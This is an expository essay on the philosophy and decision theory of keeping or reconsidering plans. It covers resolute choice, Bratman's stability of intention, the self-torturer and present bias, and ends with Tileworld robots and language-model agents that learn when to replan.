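McClennen denies that a resolute agent acts against its preferences. In a note to *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 1988), he says that such an agent always does what it most prefers among the actions open to it, although it might prefer the outcome of another action, considered separately. So on arrival, Ruth prefers gambling as she planned, even though she would take the $3,000 if she faced the same choice for the first time. McClennen knows that psychologists have documented many preferences that vary with context and seem irrational, but he suggests that some such preferences are useful and therefore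 rational.

Gustafsson argues that when Ruth arrives, her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and having adopted it gives her no reason to follow it. He also thinks she has no reason to care whether she has been money-pumped, because by then the loss is a sunk cost. Some defenders of the resolute agent say she has a second-order preference (a preference about which preferences to act on) for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that if she cares about being steadfast, her ordinary preferences should already include this, so the same objection applies.

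McClennen moves from "useful" to "rational", a step Parfit rejected when Gauthier took it, and it seems no safer here. But Gustafsson also relies on a controversial assumption. He admits that he is restricting what people can rationally prefer, which neither a purely formal decision theory nor instrumental rationality does. If Ruth really cares about sticking to her plans, she is not instrumentally irrational just because that is an odd thing to care about. But she is then an ordinary maximiser with an unusual end, which is a problem for McClennen because he has given people who lack that end no reason to gamble.

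The most modest version requires an agent to follow its plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help Ruth, who prefers the $3,000, or Alex in the pump with foresight. It could help an agent that has no preference between keeping to its plan and departing from it, but Gustafsson doubts that departing would be irrational even then.

Philosophers haven't settled the matter since. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article cites Gustafsson's defence of money pumps, but says that resoluteness may still resolve many puzzles about choice over time if McClennen, Gauthier or Bratman is on the right track, which it calls "a big if". It adds that McClennen's theory requires drinking the toxin, which counts against the theory for people who find drinking it plainly irrational.

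### Cooperation between successive selves

Even if it would be rational for Ruth to be resolute, she may be unable to be. McClennen raises this objection himself. Perhaps people can make resolutions but can't carry them out, so anyone who tries to be resolute will behave just like a myopic agent. Sophisticated choice would then not be inferior, since we can't criticize an agent for not following a plan it couldn't have followed.

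The objection is convincing in a case that Lotito takes from the economist Peter Hammond. A man would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and stop before it harms him, but he is certain that once he starts, he will want to continue. If he is resolute, he takes the drug and then stops. Most people would advise him to be sophisticated and not start.

In other cases, resolve is less clearly impossible. Ruth is physically able to gamble, and she does not crave the $3,000. If the only reason to think she can't gamble is that a rational agent would take the money, the objection relies on separability, which McClennen denies.

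McClennen describes the problem as one between an agent's earlier and later selves. According to the philosopher Adrian Piper in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answers that the earlier self has some control over the later one, and that the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolution when this is the best arrangement for the agent's successive selves.

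How far this answer helps Ruth depends on what she would do otherwise. If she would pay to bind herself, her later self will face the gamble either way and is better off without having paid the $50. But if nobody offers to bind her, a sophisticated Ruth would otherwise take the $3,000 when she arrives, which her later self prefers, so carrying out the plan makes her later self worse off. Even where the later self gains, she could do better still by letting the earlier self save the fee and then taking the $3,000. She is in the same position as Anna after Ben has helped with her harvest.

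In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (1998) tries to turn this cooperation into a procedure that a person or a computer could follow. One of his examples, with illustrative sums added here, concerns a player who dislikes unknown odds. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If she stays in the game, someone will toss a coin. She can then bet $100 on red, or on black if the coin landed heads and yellow if it landed tails. Betting on black or yellow also earns her $2, win or lose.

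Before the toss, her best plan is to bet on black after heads and yellow after tails. The coin cancels out the unknown proportion, so this plan gives her exactly a one in three chance of winning. But after the toss, she will face a single colour with unknown odds, and she will prefer red. If she foresees this, she will leave the game at the start for a bet that wins in the same circumstances as her best plan but earns her only $1 extra. Whatever happens, she ends up a dollar worse off than if she had carried out her best plan.

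A plan like the one she settles for is *dominated*, meaning that another plan open to her never does worse and sometimes does better. Jaffray wants to stop agents from following dominated plans. The simplest remedy is for the earliest self to choose the whole plan and for the later selves to obey. But this could mean comparing an enormous number of plans, and he doubts that later selves would always comply. He therefore considers weaker forms of cooperation:

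- Each self refuses only those steps that belong to no undominated plan, and otherwise does what it likes. This prevents money pumps, and the agent never pays to avoid information. But it can still end up with a dominated plan, because each step may belong to a different undominated plan.
- The selves consider only continuations that belong to undominated plans, and work backwards from the end of the tree to choose one. This guarantees an undominated plan, but it may require a self to accept something much worse than it could have had.
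- Each self accepts only a limited loss by its own standard. This is more realistic, but sometimes no acceptable plan is left.

McClennen also wanted more than the avoidance of dominated plans. In Ruth's case, the weakest form of cooperation would stop her from paying the $50. But on arrival she would still take the $3,000, because that plan leaves her better off when the gamble would have failed, and so isn't dominated. At the start, this would give her a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, which she likes less than paying to bind herself.

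### Planning around present bias

Putting things off is a simpler and more familiar way of abandoning plans. Economists call the tendency to give too much weight to immediate burdens and benefits *present bias*. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, model it by multiplying an agent's immediate burdens and benefits by a number $b$ greater than 1. A naive agent expects to be free of the bias from tomorrow, while a sophisticated agent knows that it will persist.

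Suppose that $b$ is 2 and that writing a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday, the naive agent compares a perceived effort of 2 today with 1.5 tomorrow, and waits. On Friday, it compares 3 with 2.25 and waits again, so it spends 2.25 units on Saturday. The sophisticated agent realises on Thursday that it would wait on Friday. It therefore compares 2 now with 2.25 on Saturday and writes the report on Thursday, spending 1 unit. If the effort required kept growing by half every day for ten days, the naive agent would spend about 58 units, while the sophisticated agent would still spend 1.

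Foresight doesn't always produce the best result. If Friday were the deadline, both agents would wait and pay 1.5. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent never pays more than $b$ times the lowest possible cost, however long the task is, whereas a naive agent's costs can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Let $C_s(u)$ be what the sophisticated agent will actually pay from stage $u$ onwards, $C_o(u)$ the least it could pay, and $c(u,v)$ the cost of the best next step, which leads to stage $v$. Then

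$$C_s(u)\le b\,c(u,v)+C_s(v)\le b\,c(u,v)+b\,C_o(v)=b\,C_o(u)$$

The first inequality holds because the agent takes whichever step has the lowest perceived cost, and the actual cost of that step is no higher. The second holds if the bound is true at the next stage. The bound is true at the last stage, where only one step remains, so one can work backwards to the start.

With rewards, the comparison reverses. Suppose a prize worth 1 grows by half every day for ten days, to about 58, and the agent can take it on any day. A sophisticated agent knows that on the ninth day it would take the prize instead of waiting one more day. It would therefore take it on the eighth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so it takes the prize immediately and gets 1. A naive agent keeps expecting to wait until the end, but takes the prize on the ninth day and gets about 38. Kleinberg and colleagues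 show that a naive agent always gets at least $1/b$ of the best possible reward, but a sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small share of it. Precommitment, in which someone removes a small, well-chosen fraction of the options at the start, makes the sophisticated agent's worst possible loss far smaller.

Foresight can even make a larger reward less motivating. In one of their examples, where $b$ is again 2, the first half of a job costs 3. The agent can then finish immediately for 3 more, or postpone the rest, which will then cost 5. For a reward of 9, it knows it would never do the postponed work, because it would feel like 10. So it expects to finish promptly, sees a total cost of 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, and starts. For a reward of 10, it would be willing to do the postponed work, and so would postpone it. The total cost then looks like 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, so it doesn't start.

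These results show that planning around one's future choices can leave an agent much worse off, as McClennen said. But being resolute doesn't always do better. If a resolute agent made its plan for the report on Wednesday, when none of the losses was immediate, it would plan to write it on Thursday and would lose 1. If it made its plan on Thursday, it would plan to write the report on Friday, and sticking to that plan would make it lose 1.5. The sophisticated agent, starting on Thursday with the same bias, loses 1.

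## Why a planning agent keeps its intentions

Ruth and the report writer could work out every possible plan without spending time or effort. Most agents can't, and the philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of planning around that limitation in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future when they could wait and decide at the time. One answer is that deliberation takes time, which is often short at the moment of acting, so it helps to have decided earlier. The other is that people have to coordinate with each other and with themselves at other times.

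In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but hasn't decided how to get to the airport. His plan is partial, and means-end coherence requires him to fill it in. His plans must also be consistent with each other and with his beliefs. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he plans to meet an old friend then, so he doesn't consider the limousine. That leaves a taxi or a bus, and he chooses between them in the ordinary way, weighing speed and convenience against cost.

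His intention to fly home thus determines which question he should answer and which answers he should ignore. Bratman calls the intention a framework reason. It doesn't count in favour of flying home the way wanting to be home does. If it did, people could give themselves a reason to do something silly just by deciding to do it, a problem known as bootstrapping.

### Leaving a decision closed

Intentions can support coordination only if they are fairly stable. If Bratman kept reconsidering when to fly, he could not sensibly arrange a taxi, and his wife could not arrange to meet him, though it would be foolish never to reconsider.

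Suppose a woman has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds at the box office that the tickets cost more than she expected. Thinking again would cost her something too. She would have to look up the concert, ring the friend she is meeting afterwards, and perhaps miss the start of the play. If all this is as bad for her as losing $20, there are three possibilities:

- She would still choose the theatre, so thinking again would waste $20.
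- She would switch to the concert and gain $15, so thinking again would leave her $5 worse off.
- She would switch and gain $50, so thinking again would leave her $30 better off.

She should reconsider only if she would gain the $50, but she can't find this out without doing most of the reconsidering. Bratman therefore thinks people mostly rely on habits, and that we should judge these habits by how well they serve a person's ends in the long run. If she has a hundred surprises like this, and they divide 80, 15 and 5 between the three possibilities, reconsidering every time would gain her $475 and cost her $2,000. She would do much better if she never reconsidered. Her best habit would be to reconsider only when something seemed badly wrong, although she would sometimes end up at the wrong show.

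On Bratman's view, if it was reasonable for an agent to form an intention, and reasonable habits then lead her not to reconsider it, it is reasonable for her to carry it out, even if she would have changed her mind had she stopped to think. These habits also make her easier to rely on, both for others and for herself. A friend who knows that she rarely cancels a lunch date will go further out of his way to meet her, and she can make sacrifices for a book now if she trusts herself not to abandon it.

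Bratman judges habits by their results and acts by the habits behind them. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected to a similar theory in ethics. He argued that if a rule is worth having only because of its good results, following it when breaking it would clearly have better results looks like superstition. Bratman accepts that this objection applies to his own theory, and he limits the theory to cases where it isn't obvious to an agent that reconsidering is worth the trouble. When it is obvious, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, she must reconsider.

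### The second glass of wine

Temptation is a harder case, because the agent may already have reconsidered. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005), a diner enjoys a glass of wine but finds that a second one ruins her work after dinner. She prefers one glass to two, and adopts a policy of stopping at one. But during dinner, with the second glass in front of her, she prefers two, just this once. Later in the evening, her old preference returns.

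If she never asked herself whether to have the second glass, her good habits would be enough to justify refusing it. But suppose she does ask, and finds that she would clearly rather drink it. Bratman thinks the general usefulness of stable plans still creates a presumption in favour of her policy. Normally, though, a clear preference for something else defeats that presumption, since sticking to the policy regardless would be another form of superstition. He therefore needs to explain why her preference at dinner might not defeat it.

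One explanation concerns self-government. Instrumental rationality serves the agent's ends, so when her attitudes conflict, we have to ask which of them have the authority to represent where she stands. Bratman argues that an attitude has this authority largely because it organises her thought and action over time and so helps make hers a single continuing life. Her policy connects hundreds of evenings, whereas her preference for a second glass covers only this one, so the policy has the better claim to represent where she stands. By that standard, it can be instrumentally rational for her to refuse the glass.

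The argument from habits is that keeping intentions tends to get people more of what they want, while the argument from self-government is that keeping them is part of being an agent who directs her own life. Someone could accept either argument without the other. Metapsychology's review of Bratman's later book on the subject, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, finds little fault with what he says about self-government but questions why practical benefits aren't enough on their own.

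The wine case suggests why Bratman wanted more, since the practical benefits of keeping an intention seem to end once the diner has reconsidered. But the appeal to self-government gives long-standing policies too much credit. Kate, the writer who works until she collapses, might have a firm policy of never stopping in the middle of a chapter. If she sees at midnight, for once, that she ought to go to bed, her policy has organised far more of her life than this thought has. But the policy is still bad, and it would be odd to say she governs herself better by ignoring the thought.

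### Regret

Bratman's other explanation does better with Kate. It adds a no-regret condition, which course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) divide into two parts. For it to be rational to stick to a plan against one's present preference, both must hold:

- If one sticks to the plan, one will be glad at the end of it.
- If one doesn't, one will regret it at the end.

The diner meets both parts, because by bedtime she will be glad if she stopped at one glass and sorry if she didn't. Kate might well not meet them, since in the morning she may be glad that she slept. Bratman thinks anticipated regret matters because planning agents normally identify with how they will later see things. The diner's knowledge that she will regret the second glass undermines her preference for it, and the presumption in favour of her policy stands.

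But people can be glad for bad reasons. Suppose a man has planned to join a sect and has doubts at the gate. He knows that a few months of its teaching would make him glad he had joined, and that he would regret turning back, because he regrets every opportunity he misses. He meets both parts of the condition, yet going home hardly seems irrational. Bratman could reply that the man need not identify with the person the sect would turn him into, just as Parfit's young nobleman need not care what he will think of his donations at 60. This reply is reasonable, but it means that regret matters only when the agent already accepts the later point of view as her own.

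Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, narrows the condition to regret at having trusted one's own intention. This doesn't help with the sect, since a contented convert won't regret having trusted his plan to join.

### Refusing to reconsider

Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), thinks the diner should not have reopened the question. He calls an intention a resolution if its purpose is to hold out against desires the agent expects to have later. Temptation often changes what people judge best as well as what they want. A diner who thinks again with the glass in front of her will probably conclude that tonight is an exception, and she will then have every reason to drink. So Holton argues that it can be rational for the diner to have a tendency not to reconsider her resolutions, and rational to act on one she hasn't reconsidered. She can still think about the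 wine and remind herself why she made the resolution, without asking whether to keep it.

Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, criticises both Holton and Bratman and describes the difficulty they share. What is rational for the diner at eight o'clock should surely depend on how things look to her then. If she would drop her resolution if she reconsidered it, it is hard to see how declining to reconsider could make keeping it rational.

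Holton has a good answer if the diner knows that wine impairs her judgement. She can then distrust any argument for drinking that occurs to her at dinner, as a tired driver distrusts the thought that he is fine to keep going. But his answer works only if she can recognise temptation. On some evenings she will have no work to do, and a second glass will do no harm. She won't notice these evenings if she never looks at the question again, but even a brief check could tempt her to drink on an evening when she shouldn't.

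### The self-torturer

A person can keep choosing "just one more" without ever changing his mind. Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, imagines someone who inherits a cellar of fine wine and then learns from his doctor that he will die within a year if he keeps drinking. One more bottle would make almost no difference to his health, and he would enjoy it a great deal. The same is true every evening until the cellar is empty.

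*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn 1990) is the purest version of this problem:

1. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000.
2. Each week, he can leave the dial where it is or turn it up by one setting. He can never turn it down or take the device off.
3. He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, and he gets $10,000 for each turn.
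4. Each turn therefore looks worth making, since he gets $10,000 for a change too slight to notice.
5. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in agony. He would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

The self-torturer prefers each setting to the one before it, but he prefers the first to the last. His preferences are circular, like Alex's about computers. Alex's preferences look eccentric, but most people seem to share the self-torturer's. They would take $10,000 for an increase in pain that they couldn't feel, but refuse any sum for a lifetime of agony.

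Foresight would prevent the worst result. Suppose that refusing a turn ends the offers, and that the man would rather stop than end up 400 or more settings higher. At 600 he would see that continuing would take him to 1,000, so he would stop. At 200 he would see that continuing would take him to 600, so he would stop and keep $2 million. But if the dial went up to 1,200, by the same reasoning he would refuse the first turn and get nothing. How far he should go can't plausibly depend on how many settings the dial has above the point where he would stop anyway.

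Quinn answers that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it, even though he will prefer to go one setting further when he gets there. White (2017) describes this as the most common kind of answer. It requires the man to act on an earlier decision against his present preference, as McClennen's resolute agents do. Bratman tries to justify this with the no-regret condition. If the man planned to stop at 25 and goes on to 26, he will have no better reason to stop at 26 than he had at 25. He can therefore expect to continue all the way to 1,000 and regret it.

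Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), doubt that a rational person would slide. He knows the last setting is unacceptable, so he can expect to stop somewhere before it. If he planned to stop at 25 but stops at 26, he has another payment and feels no worse, and it is hard to see what he did wrong. This seems right, and it counts against Quinn too. A plan may be a good way to make sure he stops, but that doesn't make stopping at a different setting irrational.

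On their own account, the self-torturer has two projects, leading a life fairly free of pain and making a decent amount of money. Both are vague, because no particular moment determines whether he succeeds. Writing a book is similar. Nobody fails to write a book because she read one more article, but she will fail if she reads one more every time she would like to. Instrumental rationality requires her to do enough writing over the months, and allows her to write on a given afternoon even if she would rather read. Likewise, the self-torturer must stop at an acceptable setting, but it may be any of them. If he goes too far, his series of choices is irrational even though no single choice was.

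Chrisoula Andreou reaches a similar result. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Trivial* (2014), she distinguishes comparing two options from placing them in categories such as "fine" and "terrible". The man prefers each setting to the one before, but acting on those preferences every time would take him from a setting he considers fine to one he considers terrible. She argues that a rational agent doesn't follow such preferences into a worse category when he could have stayed in a better one. Like Tenenbaum and Raffman, she allows him to stop without a plan and without giving up his preferences. Neither account identifies the best setting or exactly which settings are acceptable, but he can avoid the unclear ones by stopping early.

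### Whether his preferences are defective

All these answers accept the man's preferences. There is a simple argument against doing so. Let $D(k)$ be the amount of money that would just compensate him for living with the pain at setting $k$. If he would give back $10 million to escape setting 1,000, then

$$D(1000)-D(0)=\sum_{k=1}^{1000}\bigl[D(k)-D(k-1)\bigr]>10{,}000{,}000$$

Avoiding all thousand increases is worth more than $10 million, so avoiding at least one of them must be worth more than $10,000. At that setting, he is wrong to think the turn is a good bargain. He will live with each increase for the rest of his life, and a thousandth of lifelong agony could easily be worth more than $10,000 to avoid, even if he can't feel it separately.

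The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy give a reason to think the self-torturer's pain could increase without his feeling the difference. Suppose he tries the settings many times in random order and describes each one. If he called one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next 4 per cent of the time, that would be evidence that the second hurts slightly more, even though he could never tell them apart side by side.

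Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe it on other occasions. They also argue that if he should refuse a turn in the series, he should refuse the same trade on its own. They imagine a man with a bad back whom researchers offer $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Surely this man may take the money, but that doesn't show that the self-torturer should accept $10,000 at every level of pain, as Quinn's argument requires. They reply to this kind of point by raising the payments, but if the payments are high enough, a lifetime of pain might be worth it to him, and then there is no puzzle.

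In their best example, which doesn't depend on unnoticeable differences, each cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of cancer and gives the same pleasure. If the first is worth the risk, expected utility theory implies that every later one is too. But many people think it reasonable to smoke a few and stop, because they accept each small risk but reject the large risk of smoking thousands.

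Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, suspects that much of this depends on the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet removing them all does. We don't respond to that paradox by adopting a special theory of rational choice. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that our interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree rather than vague, so each small reduction in pain is a small improvement.

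Most people's preferences, then, are probably defective, because they consider each small harm on its own and treat it as no harm. But someone might care only about differences he can feel, and his preferences would then be circular without resting on a mistake. Comparing each setting only with the next will serve his ends badly, but this doesn't make instrumental rationality self-defeating, because he also wants a bearable life, and stopping in time is a means to that.

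### Why Bratman would not drink the toxin

Bratman defends the diner who keeps to her policy, and McClennen argued that he should also defend the woman who drinks Kavka's toxin after the money has arrived. She has to coordinate what she intends at midnight with what she does the next afternoon, and a policy of sticking to her intentions would solve that problem and make her rich. Bratman judges habits by their results, including the benefits of coordination, so his theory seems to favour drinking.

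Bratman replies that McClennen has dropped the limit on the theory. By the afternoon, the woman can plainly see that drinking will only make her ill. She has learned nothing new since midnight, which would normally be a reason not to reconsider. But an agent who accepts a policy for its results can't ignore such an obvious case against following it.

The no-regret condition gives the same answer, and shows where Bratman differs from Gauthier. Applied to three of the plans discussed so far, it gives these results:

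| Plan | At the end, if she keeps it | At the end, if she drops it | No-regret condition | Gauthier's 1994 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at one glass | She is glad | She regrets it | Met | Keep it, by her usual ranking |
| Drink the toxin | She wishes she had poured it away | She is glad | Not met | Keep it |
| Return Ben's help | She has 8 and could have had 10 | She has 10 | Not met | Keep it |

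Gauthier compares keeping a commitment with never having made it, so the woman with the toxin should be pleased to be rich and ill when she could have been poor and well. Bratman compares keeping it with dropping it, and she would rather be rich and well than rich and ill. Bratman's comparison seems more natural for someone deciding whether to drink, since being poor and well is no longer an option. But it also means his theory offers Anna very little. Once she is in Florida, she won't regret having left Ben to harvest alone, unless she cares about more than her payoffs. And if she can foresee this, she still can't give Ben the sincere assurance that would get her his help.

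In "The Interplay of Intention and Reason" (2013), Bratman is more sympathetic to Gauthier. He takes from *Assure and Threaten* the suggestion that doing what one has undertaken to do may play a special part in a life that goes well, and he connects this with self-government over time. Suppose Anna accepts a standard of deliberation on which she keeps her assurances. Keeping one is then part of governing her life by her own standard, so accepting the standard gives her some further reason to follow it. Bratman uses this idea to adjust Gauthier's theory in response to Kieran Setiya's worry that such theories fragment practical reason.

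Unlike Gauthier's original theory, the adjustment gives Anna something to weigh against the 2 she loses by helping Ben. Whether it is enough depends on how much she cares about governing her own life. If she cares a great deal, she is close to the position MacIntosh recommended, in which helping Ben is what she most wants to do. The Foole can also govern his own life, by consistently following his standard of doing whatever benefits him most at the time.

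In 1992 Bratman made one exception to his verdict on the toxin. The objection about superstition applies to an agent who justifies both her policies and her acts to herself. An engineer designing an artificial planner only has to build in the strategies that will work best in the long run. If a machine would do better in the long run by sticking to its intentions, even when dropping them was obviously better at the time, Bratman thought its designer might reasonably build it that way. Such a machine could collect the million dollars, and would then drink the toxin.

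## When to reconsider a plan in a changing environment

Someone who designs a machine to stick to its intentions still has to decide when it should reconsider them. In the toxin puzzle, nothing relevant changes between midnight and the time for drinking, but most agents act in a world that changes as they carry out their plans, and thinking takes time. A robot that works out the best act afresh at every step may find that its answer is already out of date, and may never finish anything, while one that never reconsiders will keep carrying out plans that no longer make sense.

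In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned Bratman's theory of planning into an outline design for an artificial agent. They thought neither existing approach took the problem of reasoning with limited time in a changing world seriously enough. Most planning programs were designed on the assumption that the world would not change while they ran, and decision theory assumed that the agent already had a list of options and could compare them instantly.

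### A filter for options

In their design, an agent's existing plans limit how much it has to think about:

1. The agent comes up with options. Some are means to ends it already intends, and others are opportunities or threats it has just noticed.
2. A compatibility filter compares each option with the agent's plans. The agent weighs the compatible options against each other in the ordinary way.
3. A second mechanism, the filter override, looks for signs that an option deserves attention even if it conflicts with a plan. If a conflicting option triggers the override, the agent reopens that part of its plan and weighs the two.
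4. The agent ignores all other conflicting options.

Checking an option has to take much less work than weighing it, or the filter would save no effort, so the filter may be crude. It might reject anything that overlaps in time with something the agent already intends to do, even if this sometimes excludes an option the agent could have fitted in.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider its plan, and bold when it keeps to the plan anyway. They illustrate both with Rosie, a repair robot that plans to fix a computer terminal by replacing its picture tube.

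| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was this worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, which is slightly better than replacing it | Reconsiders at length, and repairs it | No, the thinking cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, the thinking changed nothing |
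| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | No, it missed a cheap improvement |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would delay important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie fits the worse tube and would have chosen the other one if it had reconsidered. But the delay would have outweighed the benefit of the better tube, so carrying on was not a mistake. As with the theatre tickets, reconsidering is worthwhile only if it would lead to an improvement that outweighs the time and effort of thinking. The agent can't know this beforehand, so it has to rely on probabilities. If there is a one in ten chance that thinking again would lead to a change, and the change would save $50, the agent should spend no more than $5 worth of effort on it.

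No override can follow this rule perfectly. Bratman and colleagues point out that if an override detected exactly the cases in which deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could skip the deliberation and make the change at once. Adjusting a real override to avoid needless deliberation makes it miss more opportunities. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

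The design became known as IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. It is one of the belief-desire-intention designs, which represent what an agent wants separately from what it has decided to do. *Planning Agents* names the Procedural Reasoning System of 1987 as the first such design.

In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff illustrate the separation with a politician called Phil. He believes he could defend his seat in the House of Representatives, run for the Senate or retire. He doesn't want to retire, so his goals include only the first two. The House seat is safe and worth 200 to him, winning a Senate seat is worth 300, and losing the Senate race is worth 100. Running for the Senate is therefore the better choice if his chance of winning is above one half. Once he forms an intention to run in one race, he has to prepare only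 for that race and can stop thinking about the other.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

The 1988 paper left open what should trigger the override. To test possible answers, Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated robot and environment. Tileworld is a grid with obstacles, loose tiles and holes. The robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes. The holes are worth different amounts, and they appear and vanish as the robot works. The experimenters could vary both how the robot reasoned and how the environment behaved, and they expected the best way of reasoning to depend heavily on the environment.

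The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes how this robot deliberated and when it reconsidered. In one version, it chose the hole $h$ with the highest value of

$$LV(h)=\frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h)+\sum_{i}2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)}$$

Here $\text{dist}(a,h)$ is the robot's distance from the hole, and the $t_i$ are the tiles it would need. Each tile's distance counts twice because the robot has to fetch it and bring it back. The override was simpler and made the robot consider a new hole only if it was worth at least a certain number of points more than the current one.

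Suppose the robot is heading for a hole worth 12 points, which is 6 squares away and needs one tile that is 3 squares from the hole. Its value is 12/(6 + 2 × 3) = 1. A hole worth 7 points then appears 2 squares from the robot, with a tile right next to the hole. Its value is 7/(2 + 2 × 1) = 1.75, so the robot would switch if it deliberated. But the override compares only the points, and 7 is less than 12, so the robot carries on toward the first hole. Ignoring distance saves computation, but here it makes the robot pass up the better option.

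Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) used a simpler Tileworld in which the agent filled a hole by walking to it. The agents reconsidered their plans at fixed intervals. A cautious agent reconsidered at every tick of the clock, a bold one only after finishing its current plan, and others fell in between. Effectiveness was an agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, but cautious agents did better when it changed very fast.

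A simplified calculation shows why, and why the time spent planning also matters. Suppose that every hole is 10 steps away, that each step and each plan takes one tick, and that some holes vanish when the agent is halfway there. The bold agent plans once and walks all the way, even if the hole has vanished. The cautious agent plans before every step, so it notices at once when the hole vanishes but moves at half the speed. A third agent plans once and plans again only if it sees its hole vanish, and checking for this takes no time. The table gives the average number of ticks each agent spends for every hole it fills.

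| Share of holes that vanish | Bold | Cautious | Replans when its hole vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 20 | 11 |
| Half | 22 | 30 | 17 |
| 95 per cent | 220 | 210 | 125 |

The cautious agent overtakes the bold one only when more than 90% of holes vanish. If making a plan took four ticks instead of one, the cautious agent would never catch up. If planning took no time, the cautious agent and the third agent would each need 15 ticks per hole in the middle row, and the bold agent would need 20. So caution slows an agent down because planning takes time, and if planning took no time, there would be no point in having a filter. Cariani credits the same observation to Pollack and Ringuette.

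The third agent does best because it reconsiders in response to events rather than on a schedule. Cariani expects filters to beat fixed intervals for this reason, provided the filters respond to the right things. This is plausible, but the third agent has an unfair advantage here, since it is given the one fact it needs without having to look for it.

### Estimating whether to think again

An agent can be designed to estimate whether thinking again is worthwhile, instead of having a fixed degree of boldness. The computer scientists Martijn Schut, Michael Wooldridge and Simon Parsons tried this in Tileworld. In their simpler method, as Cariani describes it, the agent divides its average distance from all the squares on the grid by the number of holes it thinks have appeared since it last deliberated. It reconsiders if the result is smaller than its distance from the hole it intends to fill.

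Suppose the intended hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 12. If one new hole has appeared, the average distance divided by the number of new holes is 12, which is more than 6, so the agent keeps its plan. If three have appeared, the result is 4, so there is a fair chance that one of them is closer than the intended hole, and the agent reconsiders.

Cariani objects that the comparison leaves out much of what matters, such as how many points the holes are worth, and that an agent with a different goal would need different numbers. But a more accurate estimate would take more work. An agent that worked out exactly how much it would gain by deliberating would already have done the deliberating, and an agent that first deliberated about whether to make the estimate would be no better off. At some point the agent has to do something without first weighing up whether to do it, which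 is the role Bratman gave to habit.

Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider its plan when a conflicting option is much better in at least one respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. In the example above, the robot would ignore the number of points but notice that the new hole was much closer. It would then compare the two holes properly and switch. This seems a sensible compromise, although he has not tested it in simulations. However, the agent would never reconsider for an option that is only slightly better in every respect, even if the improvements add up to a lot.

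### Language models that plan always, never or sometimes

The same question arises again for agents built on language models, which read a description of their situation and write their next action. A popular method called ReAct prompts the model to reason before every action, which makes the model an extremely cautious agent.

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) state a cost-benefit rule much like the one for Rosie. An agent should write a new plan only if

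$$A_{\text{plan}}>C_{\text{tokens}}+C_{\text{latency}}+C_{\text{noise}}$$

$A_{\text{plan}}$ is how much better the agent can expect to do with the new plan than with the old one. The drawbacks of replanning are the computing and time needed to write the new plan, and the harm done by changing plans too often.

The first experiments tested Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, without further training. One task was to find a way through a network while seeing only the nearby part of it. The other was Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Across runs, the model never planned, planned at every step, or planned every 2, 4, 8 or more steps, with 100 runs of each task. In both tasks it did best at an intermediate frequency, even though planning at every step used the most computing. The same pattern appeared with another model,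 Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in a set of text adventure games.

Unlike Tileworld, both tasks pause while the model writes, so the agent that always planned lost no time by doing so. Paglieri and colleagues think it did worse because it kept changing course. In the network task, it backtracked more than any other agent. They also suggest that long stretches of reasoning may distract a model from what matters. If they are right, planning did harm here mainly because each new plan gave the model another chance to make a mistake or to drop a good plan halfway. A model whose plans were always the best available would lose nothing by making a new one at every step, so frequent replanning may harm stronger models less.

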